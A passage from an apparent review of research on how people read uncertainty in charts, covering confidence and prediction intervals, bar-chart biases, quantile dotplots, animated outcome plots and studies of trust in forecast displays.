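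To find out what people had pictured, the researchers then asked them to distribute 100 balls across 20 ranges of distance for each boulder, to show where 100 slides would end up. All the groups placed the averages accurately. But people who had seen confidence intervals drew distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, when the true figure was 15.3. The other two groups' distributions were slightly too wide, at about 17.5. The chances of winning implied by the distributions were also close to those people had typed earlier. This is good evidence that the confidence intervals had misled people about how much single slides vary, and that people had not simply misunderstood the question about winning.

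Other participants in the second experiment saw a special boulder that averaged 116 metres, and the researchers put its true chance of winning at 76%. Among people who saw confidence intervals, estimates were only 3 percentage points higher than for the weaker boulder, because many people had already put their chances near 100% for that one. With prediction intervals or animation, estimates were 10 points higher and about right. Confidence intervals therefore caused the largest errors when the effect was small, and Hofman and colleagues point out that small effects are common in published research.

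In both experiments, the researchers excluded the participants, about a quarter of the total, who did not say that two equally skilled players with standard boulders each have a 50% chance of winning. Including them gave similar results.

### Experts, and charts that show both

Hofman and colleagues doubted that scientists would avoid this mistake, even though scientists have more experience with error bars than online workers do. One reason was that differences in their own results looked bigger to them when the error bars showed standard errors.

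In three randomised experiments, Zhang and colleagues showed experts charts of inferential uncertainty, outcome variability, or both. Experts who saw only inferential uncertainty substantially overestimated the effects of treatments. Those who saw both judged the results more accurately, and their other impressions of the results did not appear to change on average. This offers some reassurance to people who make charts and worry that showing more uncertainty will make their findings less convincing.

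Showing both kinds of uncertainty in one chart worked here, while adding a scatterplot to a regression table did little for the economists, perhaps because they could ignore the scatterplot and work from a table they knew well. Someone who looks at the combined chart can hardly avoid seeing the spread of outcomes. The boulder captions are consistent with this explanation, since people could skim them, but nobody has compared these arrangements directly.

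Extra numbers in the text may not help much either. In *Not a panacea*, medical students read written summaries of research, and many took statistical significance to mean that a treatment matters clinically. At least 61% did so in one of the medical examples. Adding means, standard deviations and a standardised effect size did not reduce misconceptions overall. Fewer students made the mistake in one example with a large sample and a tiny effect, but inconsistent wording in that example makes the result hard to interpret.

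### Averages drawn as bars

Hofman and colleagues marked the averages with dots because bars cause errors of their own. Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, reviewed 703 articles in leading physiology journals and found that most presented measurements in bar or line graphs. They point out that many different datasets produce the same bar. Readers have to guess how the data are distributed, and many assume the values lie inside the bar.

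When a bar represents an average, people tend to think that a value inside the bar is more likely than a value equally far beyond its tip. Newman and Scholl described this "within-the-bar bias" in 2012. *Biasing and Debiasing Health Decisions with Bar Graphs* (Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the bias affects medical choices. In the first experiment, 458 students in Granada imagined that their blood glucose had been ideal at the start of a week and had since varied by up to 20% in either direction, with an average change of zero. They therefore had no reason to raise or lower it. Some students saw a bar that rose from the bottom of the chart to zero, others saw one that hung from the top down to zero, and a control group read only the text.

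The students then used a slider to choose between a treatment that would slightly lower their glucose and one that would slightly raise it. Compared with the control group, those who saw the rising bar leaned towards raising it, and those who saw the hanging bar leaned towards lowering it. Both groups behaved as if most of their readings had been on the bar's side of zero. The effect was modest, with an average lean of 3 points for rising bars and 8 for hanging ones on a scale with 50 points on each side of "neither". Adding error bars in both directions did not reliably reduce the effect.

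Okan and colleagues expected the bias to be weaker among people with high graph literacy, the ability to understand and evaluate information in graphs, which they measured with a 13-question test. They found no relationship in the first experiment, but across all three experiments, people with higher graph literacy showed the largest biases. One explanation they suggest for the first experiment is that people who are less comfortable with graphs may have relied on the text, which gave the correct range. If so, an organisation can't prevent this error by choosing reviewers who score well on a graph test. Replacing the bars with dots did improve people's interpretations.

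In a more recent experiment, *The Paradox of Certainty*, Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2025) recorded where individual readers go wrong. They asked 221 students to drag a marker on a chart to the average fitness score of two exercise programmes. Some charts showed every score as a point, in a cloud or a sina plot. Others showed only the averages, as bars or as dots joined by a line. The task should have been trivial on the charts of averages, because the instructions stated that the dot or the top of the bar was the average. All 221 students had also passed a test on calculating averages.

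About a third of the students put the average somewhere other than the top of the bar, most often in its middle third. One explained, "I placed each average in the middle of each bar". They seem to have read the bar as the range of scores, with the highest score at the top. Almost a quarter made errors on the line graphs, often by marking a point on the line between the two dots. The errors persisted after the students had judged 64 charts of individual scores, and became slightly more common on the bar charts.

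Overall, students located averages more accurately from points showing individual scores than from bars that marked the average exactly. This advantage may not hold for every reader, since two-thirds of the students read the bars correctly and a smaller group's large errors reduced the overall accuracy. With points, nearly everyone was slightly off but few were badly wrong. When the scores were skewed, students tended to mark the median (the middle score) instead of the mean. Drawing the points over a bar gave worse results than the points alone, perhaps because the bar still distracted some students from the points.

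Someone who puts each average halfway up its bar will also see only half the difference between groups. If two bars start at zero and reach 60 and 40, that reader will think the averages are 30 and 20. Readers in the boulder game made the opposite error and exaggerated a small difference. Bar charts with confidence intervals, which are common, could therefore lead one reader to underestimate a difference and another to exaggerate it.

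### Differences between groups of people

Hofman and colleagues speculated that charts that hide outcome variability could also reinforce stereotypes, because readers who misread a confidence interval might take a clear difference between two averages to mean that everyone in one group outperforms everyone in the other.

*Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) showed participants charts of social outcomes for different groups and measured how much they agreed with "personal attributions", which explain a difference between groups by the characteristics of the people in them instead of their circumstances. In the second experiment, participants agreed with these explanations more when they saw only a dot for each group's average than when they saw prediction intervals. Together with the first experiment, this suggests that readers are less inclined to blame or credit a whole group when they can see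 how much its members differ. The researchers suspected that seeing the range of outcomes reduced agreement, in which case confidence intervals would reduce it less because they are shorter.

A personal attribution is a causal claim about why one group earns less than another, and none of these charts, including those with dots or prediction intervals, contained evidence about causes. The experiment therefore shows that the chart format affects how readily people accept an unsupported explanation. Unlike the boulder game, it did not measure accuracy against a known answer.

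### The drop at p = 0.05

Readers with statistical training often use a confidence interval as a yes-or-no test. If the 95% interval for a treatment's effect excludes zero, the result is "statistically significant" and its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The strength of the evidence changes gradually around 0.05. An estimate with a p-value of 0.04 lies 2.05 standard errors from zero, and one with a p-value of 0.06 lies 1.88.

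Helske and colleagues, in *Can Visualization Alleviate Dichotomous Thinking?* (2021), studied how confident researchers with statistical expertise were in results with p-values on either side of 0.05. Their confidence dropped suddenly around 0.05, a pattern known as the cliff effect. The drop was smaller when the chart showed the distribution along with the usual interval than when it showed the interval alone or when researchers read the numbers as text. A plain line that ends abruptly may encourage people to check only whether it includes zero. Lay readers who have never heard of the 0.05 rule may not show the same drop.

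Doctors make a related mistake. Agarwal and colleagues' *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"* reports a survey in which fewer than 20% of internal medicine physicians identified a non-zero treatment effect when the confidence interval included zero. Such an interval may also include large benefits, so it shows only that the study hasn't settled whether the treatment works.

Comparing two intervals by eye is also unreliable. If two confidence intervals don't overlap, the averages differ significantly, but many readers wrongly assume that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference. Suppose two meal companies' averages differ by 1.6 minutes, and each average has a standard error of 0.5 minutes. Each 95% interval extends about 1 minute either way, so the two overlap. But the standard error of the difference is 0.5√2, or 0.71 minutes, so the difference is 2.3 standard errors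 from zero, past the usual threshold of 1.96. An analyst who wants readers to judge the difference should draw an interval for the difference itself.

### When the question is about the average

A confidence interval is the right choice when the decision depends on an average. Suppose the first meal company averages 30 minutes an order and its rival 32 because the first has better routing software, and the rival is thinking of buying the same software for its 100,000 orders a month. A typical customer would hardly notice the difference, but saving 2 minutes an order would save the rival about 3,300 hours a month. With 400 timed orders from each company, the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 0.6 to 3.4 minutes an order, or from about 1,000 to 5,700 hours a month. The rival needs that range to decide whether the software is worth its price. Prediction intervals of about 10 to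 50 and 12 to 52 minutes would be of little use for this decision, and a manager who saw them might conclude that the software makes no difference.

Hofman and colleagues chose to ask about individual outcomes, and acknowledge that a policy maker may care more about the average. They did not test whether people who see prediction intervals wrongly conclude that two averages are the same. Prediction intervals did best in the study, but every question suited them, and they might not have done best on a question such as "How sure are you that the special boulder slides farther on average?" Drawing both intervals on one axis would not fully solve this, because the axis has to be long enough to show individual outcomes, which makes a small difference between averages hard to see.

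The boulder players received a flat payment of 75 cents or a dollar, and their Ice Dollars were worthless, so their choices didn't affect their earnings. They knew nothing about boulder sliding beyond what the researchers told them, whereas a loan officer or a nurse can compare a chart with experience. Each participant saw one chart and never found out who won. Over 50 rounds, someone who expected to win 86% of the time would win about 29 times instead of the expected 43, and might well become more cautious. A single judgment can't show whether people would correct themselves in this way, or whether reviewers who rarely learn the outcomes of their cases would keep making the same mistake.

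## Experiments on charts that show possible outcomes

In the boulder game, people who watched an animation of individual boulder slides judged their chances about as well as people who saw prediction intervals. Researchers had expected charts of possible outcomes to help because viewers can count cases without knowing what an interval is.

The idea of showing possible outcomes comes from research on probabilities expressed in words. Suppose 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 90% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. It is easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. Only 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer. *Uncertain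 About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which 79% of gynaecologists answered a question of this kind incorrectly. After training in turning percentages into counts, 87% answered correctly.

### How the two formats work

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, introduced the quantile dotplot for phone screens. To draw one for a bus, an analyst does the following:

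1. Fit a model that gives a probability for every possible arrival time.
2. Find the times by which the bus will have arrived with probability 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%. These are 20 equally spaced quantiles of the prediction.
3. Draw a dot at each of these times and stack the dots that fall close together.

Suppose the model predicts that a bus will arrive at 8:10, and arrival times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The first three of the chart's 20 dots fall at about 8:00, 8:03 and 8:04, and the fourth falls just after 8:05. A rider who will reach the stop at 8:05 counts three dots before that time and reads a 15% risk of missing the bus. The exact figure is 15.9%. With 20 dots, the count is never more than 2.5 percentage points off, unless the stacking moves a dot past the rider's time. The analyst could instead sample 20 arrival times at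 random, but then the same prediction would look different each time.

In a hypothetical outcome plot, each frame shows a new random draw for every quantity in the model. To judge how often one meal company delivers faster than its rival, a viewer counts the frames in which its time is shorter. If the true share is p, the standard error of the viewer's count after n frames is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the two meal companies, where p is 56%, this is about 18 percentage points after 8 frames and 5 points after 100. At 400 milliseconds a frame, 100 frames take 40 seconds. But unlike separate error bars or violin plots, the animation can show whether two quantities rise and fall together, as delivery times might if rain delays both companies on the same evenings.

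### Animated outcomes against static charts

In a 2015 experiment, Hullman and colleagues randomly assigned 288 online workers to see imaginary measurements of chemicals in vials of sea water as error bars, violin plots or animations. The error bars covered 95% of the vials, so all three formats showed how much individual vials varied. For some charts, participants estimated how often a vial would contain more chemical B than chemical A. The table gives their average error in percentage points.

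| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A, large overlap | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| B above A, moderate overlap | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B above A, small overlap | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B above A, strongly correlated | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B above both A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

In the correlated case, the averages and spreads looked the same as in the 59% case except for their height on the axis. People with static charts could not have known that the answer was 85%, so only the other rows are a fair comparison.

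The advantage mostly disappeared when the chart showed a single chemical. When the measurements varied widely, people's estimates of the chemical's average were off by 9.6 parts per million with the animation, compared with 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which marked the average directly.

The errors with static charts are so large that misjudging the spread can't fully explain them. On the question whose correct answer was 76%, more than half of the people who saw error bars answered about 50 points too low, mostly around 20% or 25%. Any answer below 50% had to be wrong, because B had the higher average. Hullman and colleagues suspect that many people had no idea how to answer, or substituted an easier question such as how far apart the averages were. The answers near 20% fit this explanation, since B's average of 60 was 20% higher than A's 50. If so, the animation helped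 partly by making the question clearer.

### Catching a bus

Kay and colleagues tested quantile dotplots on 541 people, 90% of whom already used the bus-tracking app OneBusAway. Each person saw four formats: a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots, a row of 50 stripes, and a density plot, a curve that peaks at the most likely arrival time. Participants estimated probabilities such as the chance that the bus would come within 10 minutes.

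When the true probability was 50%, participants' estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with the 20-dot plot, 13 with the density plot and the 100-dot plot, and 16 with the stripes. The improvement over the density plot was therefore small and depended on the number of dots. People can tell how many objects are in a group of up to about five without counting, and few stacks in a 20-dot plot are taller than that. With 100 dots, participants probably gave up counting and judged the area instead.

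Reader confidence averaged 81 out of 100 with 20 dots and 73 with the next-best format. More confident answers tended to be more accurate only with 20 dots, and the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.18 between confidence and error). People found the 20-dot plot less attractive than the density plot. A few didn't want to see the uncertainty at all. Five feared becoming responsible for a wrong decision, for which they could currently "just blame the app".

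Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether these formats also improve decisions. They assigned each of 408 online workers to one of ten displays. Each worker decided up to 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop, and learned after each decision whether they had caught the bus. Workers earned coins that counted towards a cash bonus. In one scenario, they gained 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop.

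The best choice depends on how the risk changes from minute to minute. Suppose the next bus comes 30 minutes after the first. Missing the first bus costs 14 coins of brunch and 14 coins of waiting for each of those 30 minutes, or 840 coins in total. Staying at home for one more minute gains 8 coins of television and saves 14 coins of waiting, or 22 in total. The extra minute is worth it as long as the chance of the bus coming in that minute is below 22/840, or 2.6%.

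By the end of the experiment, people with a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff. People who saw only a predicted time did 5 percentage points worse and chose less consistently. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked nearly as well as the dot plot, although people in earlier research had found similar curves confusing.

The researchers also tested single sentences that gave a time and the probability that the bus would arrive at that time or later. Sentences using a 60% or 99% probability worked almost as well as a 20-dot plot, but those using 85% were hardly better than giving no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues see no reason to expect 60% or 99% to work best elsewhere. A sentence gives one point on the distribution, which may not suit what a rider stands to lose, whereas a dotplot lets riders choose the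 risk they will accept.

People whose display showed no uncertainty still reached about 92% of the best payoff, so there was little room for a chart to help. Participants could also learn from the result of every decision. Those with the better charts improved by about 5 percentage points over the session, which suggests that a reviewer who never learns the outcomes would benefit less from such charts.

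### Judging by the distance between averages

People may not use the spread of outcomes even when a chart shows it clearly. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) had online workers play a fantasy-sports game. Charts showed the points a team might score with and without a new player, using 95% intervals, density plots, 20-dot plots or animations. In half of the trials, the charts also marked the means. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million for the player in the hope of winning a $3.17 million award.

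Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of the award. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the player is worth buying if

chance of the award with the player > 0.50 + 1/3.17 ≈ 0.82

On these charts, that meant a player with whom the team would score more at least 74% of the time.

The analysis covered 622 people, who on average underestimated the player's effect with every format. When the charts did not mark the means, the average error was 8.6 percentage points for dotplots, 12.4 for density plots, 14.0 for animations and 14.8 for intervals.

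The participants' descriptions of what they had looked at help to explain this. Of the 442 who gave usable detail, 62% mentioned how far apart the two distributions were but not how wide they were, and only 8% compared the distance with the width. Distance alone is a poor guide to how useful a player is. A player who improved the score 74% of the time moved the average by about 3 points in the narrower charts and by nearly 10 in the wider ones. All the charts had the same axis, so an equally useful player looked much better when the distributions were wide. Participants were also too willing to buy players in those cases.

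Marking the means draws attention to this distance, and in most cases it made decisions slightly worse. With wide distributions, people on average bought players when the chance of the award was still 9.5 percentage points too low, and marking the means added about 2 points to that bias. But with narrow distributions, people who saw dotplots made nearly unbiased decisions once the means were marked. Marking the means affected estimates even less, and sometimes improved them. Of 67 people who relied on the means in the first half, 44 still tried to work them out by eye after the researchers removed the marks.

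Dotplots gave the most accurate estimates, but density plots without means gave the least biased decisions across both widths. Many people who estimated badly still decided well. One reason may be that 36% of those who described their method judged how much of a distribution lay beyond the score needed for the award, which the chart marked with a line. That is a good way to decide whether to buy the player, but it doesn't measure how often the player improves the score. The researchers also paid participants for good decisions but not for accurate estimates, so participants may have put less effort into estimating.

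### Where the advantage disappears

Animation had a large advantage over intervals in the 2015 experiment and almost none in the 2020 experiment. The average error with animation was similar in both, at 9 to 14 points for comparisons in the first and 14 in the second. The advantage shrank because errors with intervals fell from 36 points or more to about 15. The two teams calculated errors differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

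Kale and colleagues excluded 236 of their 879 recruits for failing simple checks, and the rest had 32 trials with feedback. The exclusions and the feedback would both reduce the number of people who misunderstood the question. Such misunderstandings may have caused many of the errors in the 2015 study. The animation also works best when people count how often the two teams change order, but only 19 of the 121 viewers who described their method said they had done this. Kale and colleagues suggest that having two tasks at once made people less willing to count. Reviewers with many cases to clear would probably be no more willing.

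Charts that show possible outcomes offer little when a reader needs a value that an ordinary chart already marks. In *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections*, Bannister, Blackwell and colleagues (2021) showed 380 people the same temperature projections from 15 climate models in ten different charts. Participants estimated the average, lowest and highest projected warming for a given decade and emissions scenario. The researchers did not test quantile dotplots or animations. Their "dot plots" used dots to mark summary values, as an interval plot does.

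The better of the two dot plots reduced errors by at least a quarter compared with a standard box plot, while a heat map, which shows values as colours, roughly doubled them. The estimated probability that a person would feel confident about the average also depended on the format. It was 92% with the dot plots, 61% with a radar plot and 23% with the heat map. With an infographic, it was 82% for the average but 44% for the extremes, and the infographic lacked information needed to estimate the extremes accurately. People therefore had some sense of when a chart was inadequate.

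Members of the public made errors about 1.6 times as large as scientists' when estimating the average, though half of the participants were scientists and most had a degree. The experiment measured how well people read values off a chart, so it can't show whether they understood how likely those values were.

### Reading a range as a fact

Some readers don't realise that a chart shows uncertainty, and mistake a range of possible values for a definite quantity of some other kind. Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli, who study how people read weather forecasts, call this the deterministic construal error. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a forecast that shows a range around the day's highest temperature. Some people mistake the bottom of the range for the day's lowest temperature. Similarly, people may mistake the hurricane cone for the size of the storm.

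Suppose a forecast gives a high of 20°C with a range from 16°C to 24°C. A person who makes this error expects 16°C at night and 20°C in the afternoon, and doesn't realize that either number is uncertain. If the range were widened from an 80% interval to a 95% interval, they would think the forecast was for a colder night. Someone who confuses a confidence interval with a prediction interval makes a different error, because they at least know that the range expresses uncertainty.

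Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) note in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* that charts summarising many forecasts as a central line and a band can cause this error. Fernandes and colleagues thought a sentence might prevent it, since a phrase such as "85% chance" is hard to mistake for a temperature or a time. Dots could also cause the error if a rider took 20 dots for 20 buses, especially on a screen that lists several buses.

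### Adding a statement about the model's quality

Readers who understand a charted distribution still need to know how much to trust the model behind it. Padilla and colleagues tested whether people can combine a charted distribution with a verbal statement of the forecaster's confidence.

The study's 90 online workers decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru, based on a dotplot of the night's forecast lowest temperature. Sending blankets cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000. Blankets were therefore worth sending when the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%, which on a 20-dot plot means at least four dots at or below 32°F. Participants first saw 12 dotplots without any added text, and then 36 with a line of text giving the forecasters' confidence in the forecast as high, medium or low.

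With the dotplot alone, people took slightly too much risk. They became more cautious when the chart included a statement of the forecasters' confidence, and most cautious when that confidence was low. The charts without statements always came first, so practice could explain part of the overall change. It can't explain the differences between high, medium and low confidence, because those levels appeared in random order. The effect varied widely between people. About half of the 90 participants changed the temperature at which they stopped sending blankets by no more than 1°F between the charts with no statement and those stating low confidence, while 17 changed it by more than 2°F.

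In a second experiment with 90 new participants, the width of the distribution varied too. People sensibly sent blankets at higher forecast temperatures when the distribution was wider, and the forecasters' confidence had less influence than in the first experiment. Between 32% and 41% of participants, depending on the width, even took more risk when given a low-confidence statement than when given none. Trust ratings, by contrast, rose with the forecasters' confidence but barely changed with the width of the distribution, so asking people about trust would have revealed little about whether they had noticed the width.

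Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments, with 296, 314 and 312 participants, using a line chart of predicted wind speed. A shaded band on the chart covered the middle half of the simulated wind speeds. Participants decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit in case strong winds caused a wildfire. The payoffs made switching off worthwhile when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%.

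In the first experiment, a line of text stating low confidence made people more likely to switch off the circuit when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely when it was 50% or 75%. Stating high confidence changed little. Low confidence therefore made people less decisive, whereas in the alpaca experiments it made them more cautious. Both results could arise if people treat a low-confidence forecast as closer to 50%. That would raise the perceived risk near the alpaca threshold of 16.7% and lower it when the chart showed 75%, but it doesn't explain why people were less likely to switch off the circuit at 50%.

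The other two experiments tested whether a visual signal could replace the text. Small icons below the chart or changes to the band showed confidence through colour, transparency or blur. Most of these worked much like the text, but transparent icons and a dark, blurred edge around the band made low confidence matter more below the threshold and less above it. Participants associated red, yellow and green with danger as well as uncertainty, so a red band could make people cautious for the wrong reason. "Medium" confidence had no consistent effect of its own.

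These experiments show that many people take a warning about the model into account, but not whether they adjust by the right amount. They can't show that because "low confidence" doesn't specify how often the forecast is wrong or in which direction. In the wind experiments, bonuses depended on outcomes that followed the charted probabilities, so a person who switched off the circuit at 25% because of a low-confidence warning could expect to earn less than someone who ignored it. With a real model whose forecasts were unreliable, the same choice might be correct.

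## Experiments on which charts people trust

Trust was a side question in the alpaca experiments, but other researchers have studied it directly by comparing how much people trust different charts of the same data.

### Ratings, choices and actions

Researchers usually measure trust by asking for a rating, either on a single slider from 0 to 100 or averaged over several questions. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* used a scale of twelve adjectives. Five, such as "correct" and "error-free", concern accuracy, and seven, such as "honest" and "fair", concern dependability. This scale can show whether readers doubt the data or the mapmaker, which a single slider can't.

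Researchers can also measure trust by letting people choose between sources or seeing whether they will risk something. Elhamdadi and colleagues discuss using the trust game from economics, in which one player has $100 and can send any part of it to a second player. The money triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Someone who sends $80 shows more trust than someone who sends $10, because the second player may keep it all.

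These measures can disagree because people rate a chart by itself but choose it over an alternative. If every reader rates one chart at 5.1 out of 7 and another at 5.0, the averages hardly differ, but every reader will choose the first. Actions also depend on the stakes. A person may take an umbrella because of a forecast she distrusts, since carrying one takes little effort. People use rating scales differently, so Elhamdadi and colleagues suggest asking how trusting a person is in general and measuring how far a chart raises trust above that baseline.

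Two people can give the same trust rating for different reasons. Mayr, Hynek and colleagues point out in *Trust in Information Visualization* that some readers study the information and its uncertainties closely, while others rely on superficial cues.

### Bars and sina plots

The preregistered study *Insufficient Information To Assess Trustworthiness* compared bar charts of averages with sina plots, which show every observation. Its 162 online participants saw the same scientific result from a textbook in both formats, in random order. They read values off each chart and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 100. They also rated six qualities that might underlie trust, such as accuracy, completeness and bias, and explained their answers in their own words.

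Participants' trust was 0.66 standard deviations higher for the sina plot than for the bar chart, with 70% trusting the sina plot more and 17% trusting the bar chart more. Seeing both charts may have enlarged the difference, because people who have just seen individual points can notice that the bars leave them out. When the researchers compared only the first chart each person saw, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a random person who saw the sina plot first would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the bar chart first about 62% of the time. The 0.45 difference is the better guide to everyday reading, since most readers see a result in only one format.

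Many participants reasonably complained that the bar chart gave them too little information to judge whether it was trustworthy. Participants more often trusted the sina plot by default, which is less reassuring because a dishonest author can invent points as easily as bars, and even genuine points don't show how the researchers chose the people they measured.

People may also be better at reading the format they trusted more here. *Average-Blindness and Ensemble-Acuity* found that people located averages less accurately on bar and line charts than on charts of the raw data. Wang and colleagues found that bar and line charts often caused systematic errors, but that sina plots did not guarantee more precise estimates of the average.

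### Ten simulated elections

Participants in the sina plot study never learned whether the result held up. People who follow forecasts do find out what happened, and a forecast that seemed trustworthy may then look wrong. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024), in *In Dice We Trust*, studied how trust changes in this situation. They simulated forecasts for a US presidential election in 2028 between two invented candidates, Davis and Roberts, and showed them on a realistic website. Each of 498 participants went through ten elections. The forecast appeared in one of four displays:

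- a text summary, such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", with a likely range of electoral votes for each candidate
- a quantile dotplot with 100 dots
- an interval chart, with shading to show which results were more likely
- "Plinko", an animation in which balls bounce down through rows of pegs and pile up into a dotplot

The researchers presented each display as a separate website. After each result, participants rated the accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness of the website they had used, then chose which one to use for the next election. The researchers ran three experiments, partly because adding a third option can draw choices unequally from the other two. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant would choose each display at the end.

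| Experiment | Participants | Final choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Text 44%, dotplot 37%, intervals 18% |
| 2 | 119 | Dotplot 66%, Plinko 34% |
| 3 | 79 | Text 56%, dotplot 44% |

The ratings differed much less than the choices. In the second experiment, people chose the dotplot about twice as often as Plinko but rated both at about 5 out of 7. Yang and colleagues regard choices as better evidence of what people really believe. However, a choice can also reflect convenience or taste. When participants explained their choices, 15% mentioned liking a website and 4% wanted to finish efficiently.

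Another 22% mentioned accuracy, although all the websites used the same forecasts, so none could be more accurate than the others. A participant who was using the dotplot when the favourite lost might have blamed the dotplot. Trust rose after correct forecasts. For the interval chart in the first experiment, ratings were about 0.3 points higher after a correct forecast than after an incorrect one.

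This reaction was largely unjustified. Each participant saw the favourite lose twice in ten elections. The favourites' chances of losing ranged from 5% to 44% and add up to about 2.5, so participants should have expected two or three upsets even if these probabilities were exactly right. The researchers had also selected the results so that all the forecasts were of similar quality.

They tried two ways of preventing this loss of trust. One was to correct the forecast before the vote, because people tend to treat a likely result as nearly certain. In a simplified form, the model behind the correction is

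believed probability = Φ(β × Φ⁻¹(true probability))

where Φ is the function used for the boulder game and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If β is 2, people treat a 71% chance as if it were 87%. To offset this, the researchers widened the forecast distribution, roughly doubling its standard deviation for text and dotplots. An 85% chance then appeared as about 70%, and a note told readers about the adjustment. The other method came after the vote and marked the actual result on the original forecast, so that people could see whether it lay within the expected range.

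Neither method clearly changed which websites people chose. The correction raised ratings of the dotplot by only 0.16 points. Marking the result sometimes lowered ratings, perhaps because it reminded people of the "mistake". The correction would also create a problem for reviewers, who would be checking a probability that the model had not produced.

Participants trusted a website somewhat more when it predicted that their own candidate would win, although this effect was weaker and less consistent than that of a correct forecast. In the first experiment, supporters of the Democratic candidate slightly preferred the dotplot, while other participants tended to prefer text. Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and some of the groups were small. They suggest that familiarity may partly explain the difference, since news outlets with left-leaning audiences use more graphics.

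The displays also affected behaviour. Before each result, participants decided whether to pay a small cost to vote for their candidate. When Davis had a 45% chance of winning in the first experiment, an average supporter had a 65% probability of voting after seeing the dotplot and 50% after seeing the text, even though people trusted the two displays about equally.

### Several COVID-19 forecasts on one chart

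Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, measured both how much people trusted a chart and what they predicted from it. In November 2021 they drew real forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths as lines, one for each research group. In the first experiment, 200 people each saw 16 charts. One showed a single line combining several models, 14 showed between two and 15 separate forecasts, and one showed a band labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band covered a future number of deaths, so it was really a prediction interval.

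Participants rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would increase, decrease or stay the same over the next two weeks. The researchers scored a predicted increase as 1, no change as 0 and a decrease as −1. Weekly deaths then fell by 32%, from 8,457 to 5,716, so the correct score was −1. The last column of the table shows how much closer the average prediction was to the correct score with each chart than with the interval.

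| Chart | Trust compared with the interval | Prediction closer to the actual trend by |
|---|---|---|
| Single combined forecast | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | 0.12 |
| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | 0.68 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | 0.54 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | 0.49 |

People trusted the interval most and the single line next. Among charts with several lines, trust rose with the number of lines up to about nine, then levelled off. But people made some of the worst predictions with the interval and the single line. The pattern was similar in a second experiment with 299 people, in which the lines covered about the same range as the interval.

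The charts that people trusted most also left them with the fewest doubts. In the second experiment, 49 of 99 people answered "unsure" when they saw two forecasts, compared with 5 when they saw the interval. One participant said of a single forecast that "it somehow gives off the impression that there is more certainty". Others trusted charts with more models because those charts seemed more thorough. About 17% relied on what they already knew about the pandemic, and some of them distrusted any forecast that contradicted their expectations. One participant who expected deaths to rise during the holidays rejected every chart that showed them falling or staying level.

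The researchers judged the predictions against a single outcome, which is a weakness. People made better predictions from charts with a best-case forecast than from charts with a worst-case one because deaths happened to fall. If deaths had risen, the ranking might have been reversed. People can also read a chart correctly and still make a poor prediction because the forecast was wrong. The experiments therefore show that people trusted the interval most when it led them to a poor prediction, but they don't prove that people misread it.

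A follow-up, *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024), used five forecasts and 14 measures, including trust, surprise at the outcome and mental effort. No way of selecting the lines did best on every measure. On average, people predicted best when the researchers grouped similar forecasts and picked one at random from each group. The choice of lines matters partly because readers notice accidental features. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues found that some people relied on the points where lines crossed or ended.

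In a third experiment, Padilla and colleagues tested whether people had trusted the interval because it was labeled "95%". They showed 800 people the same band with one of four labels. The average rating was 51 when the label said 25%, 53 for 50%, 70 for 95% and 67 for 99%. Readers noticed the label, but they didn't distinguish between 25% and 50%. If the band really were a 25% interval and the forecast followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval would be about six times as wide, and the forecast would be nearly useless.

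The researchers thought a rating of 50 was reasonable for a 50% interval. But a 50% interval is one that should contain the outcome half the time, and a good forecaster can honestly publish one, so the percentage is not a measure of the model's quality. Participants who matched their rating to the label may have taken the percentage for the probability that the forecast was right.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

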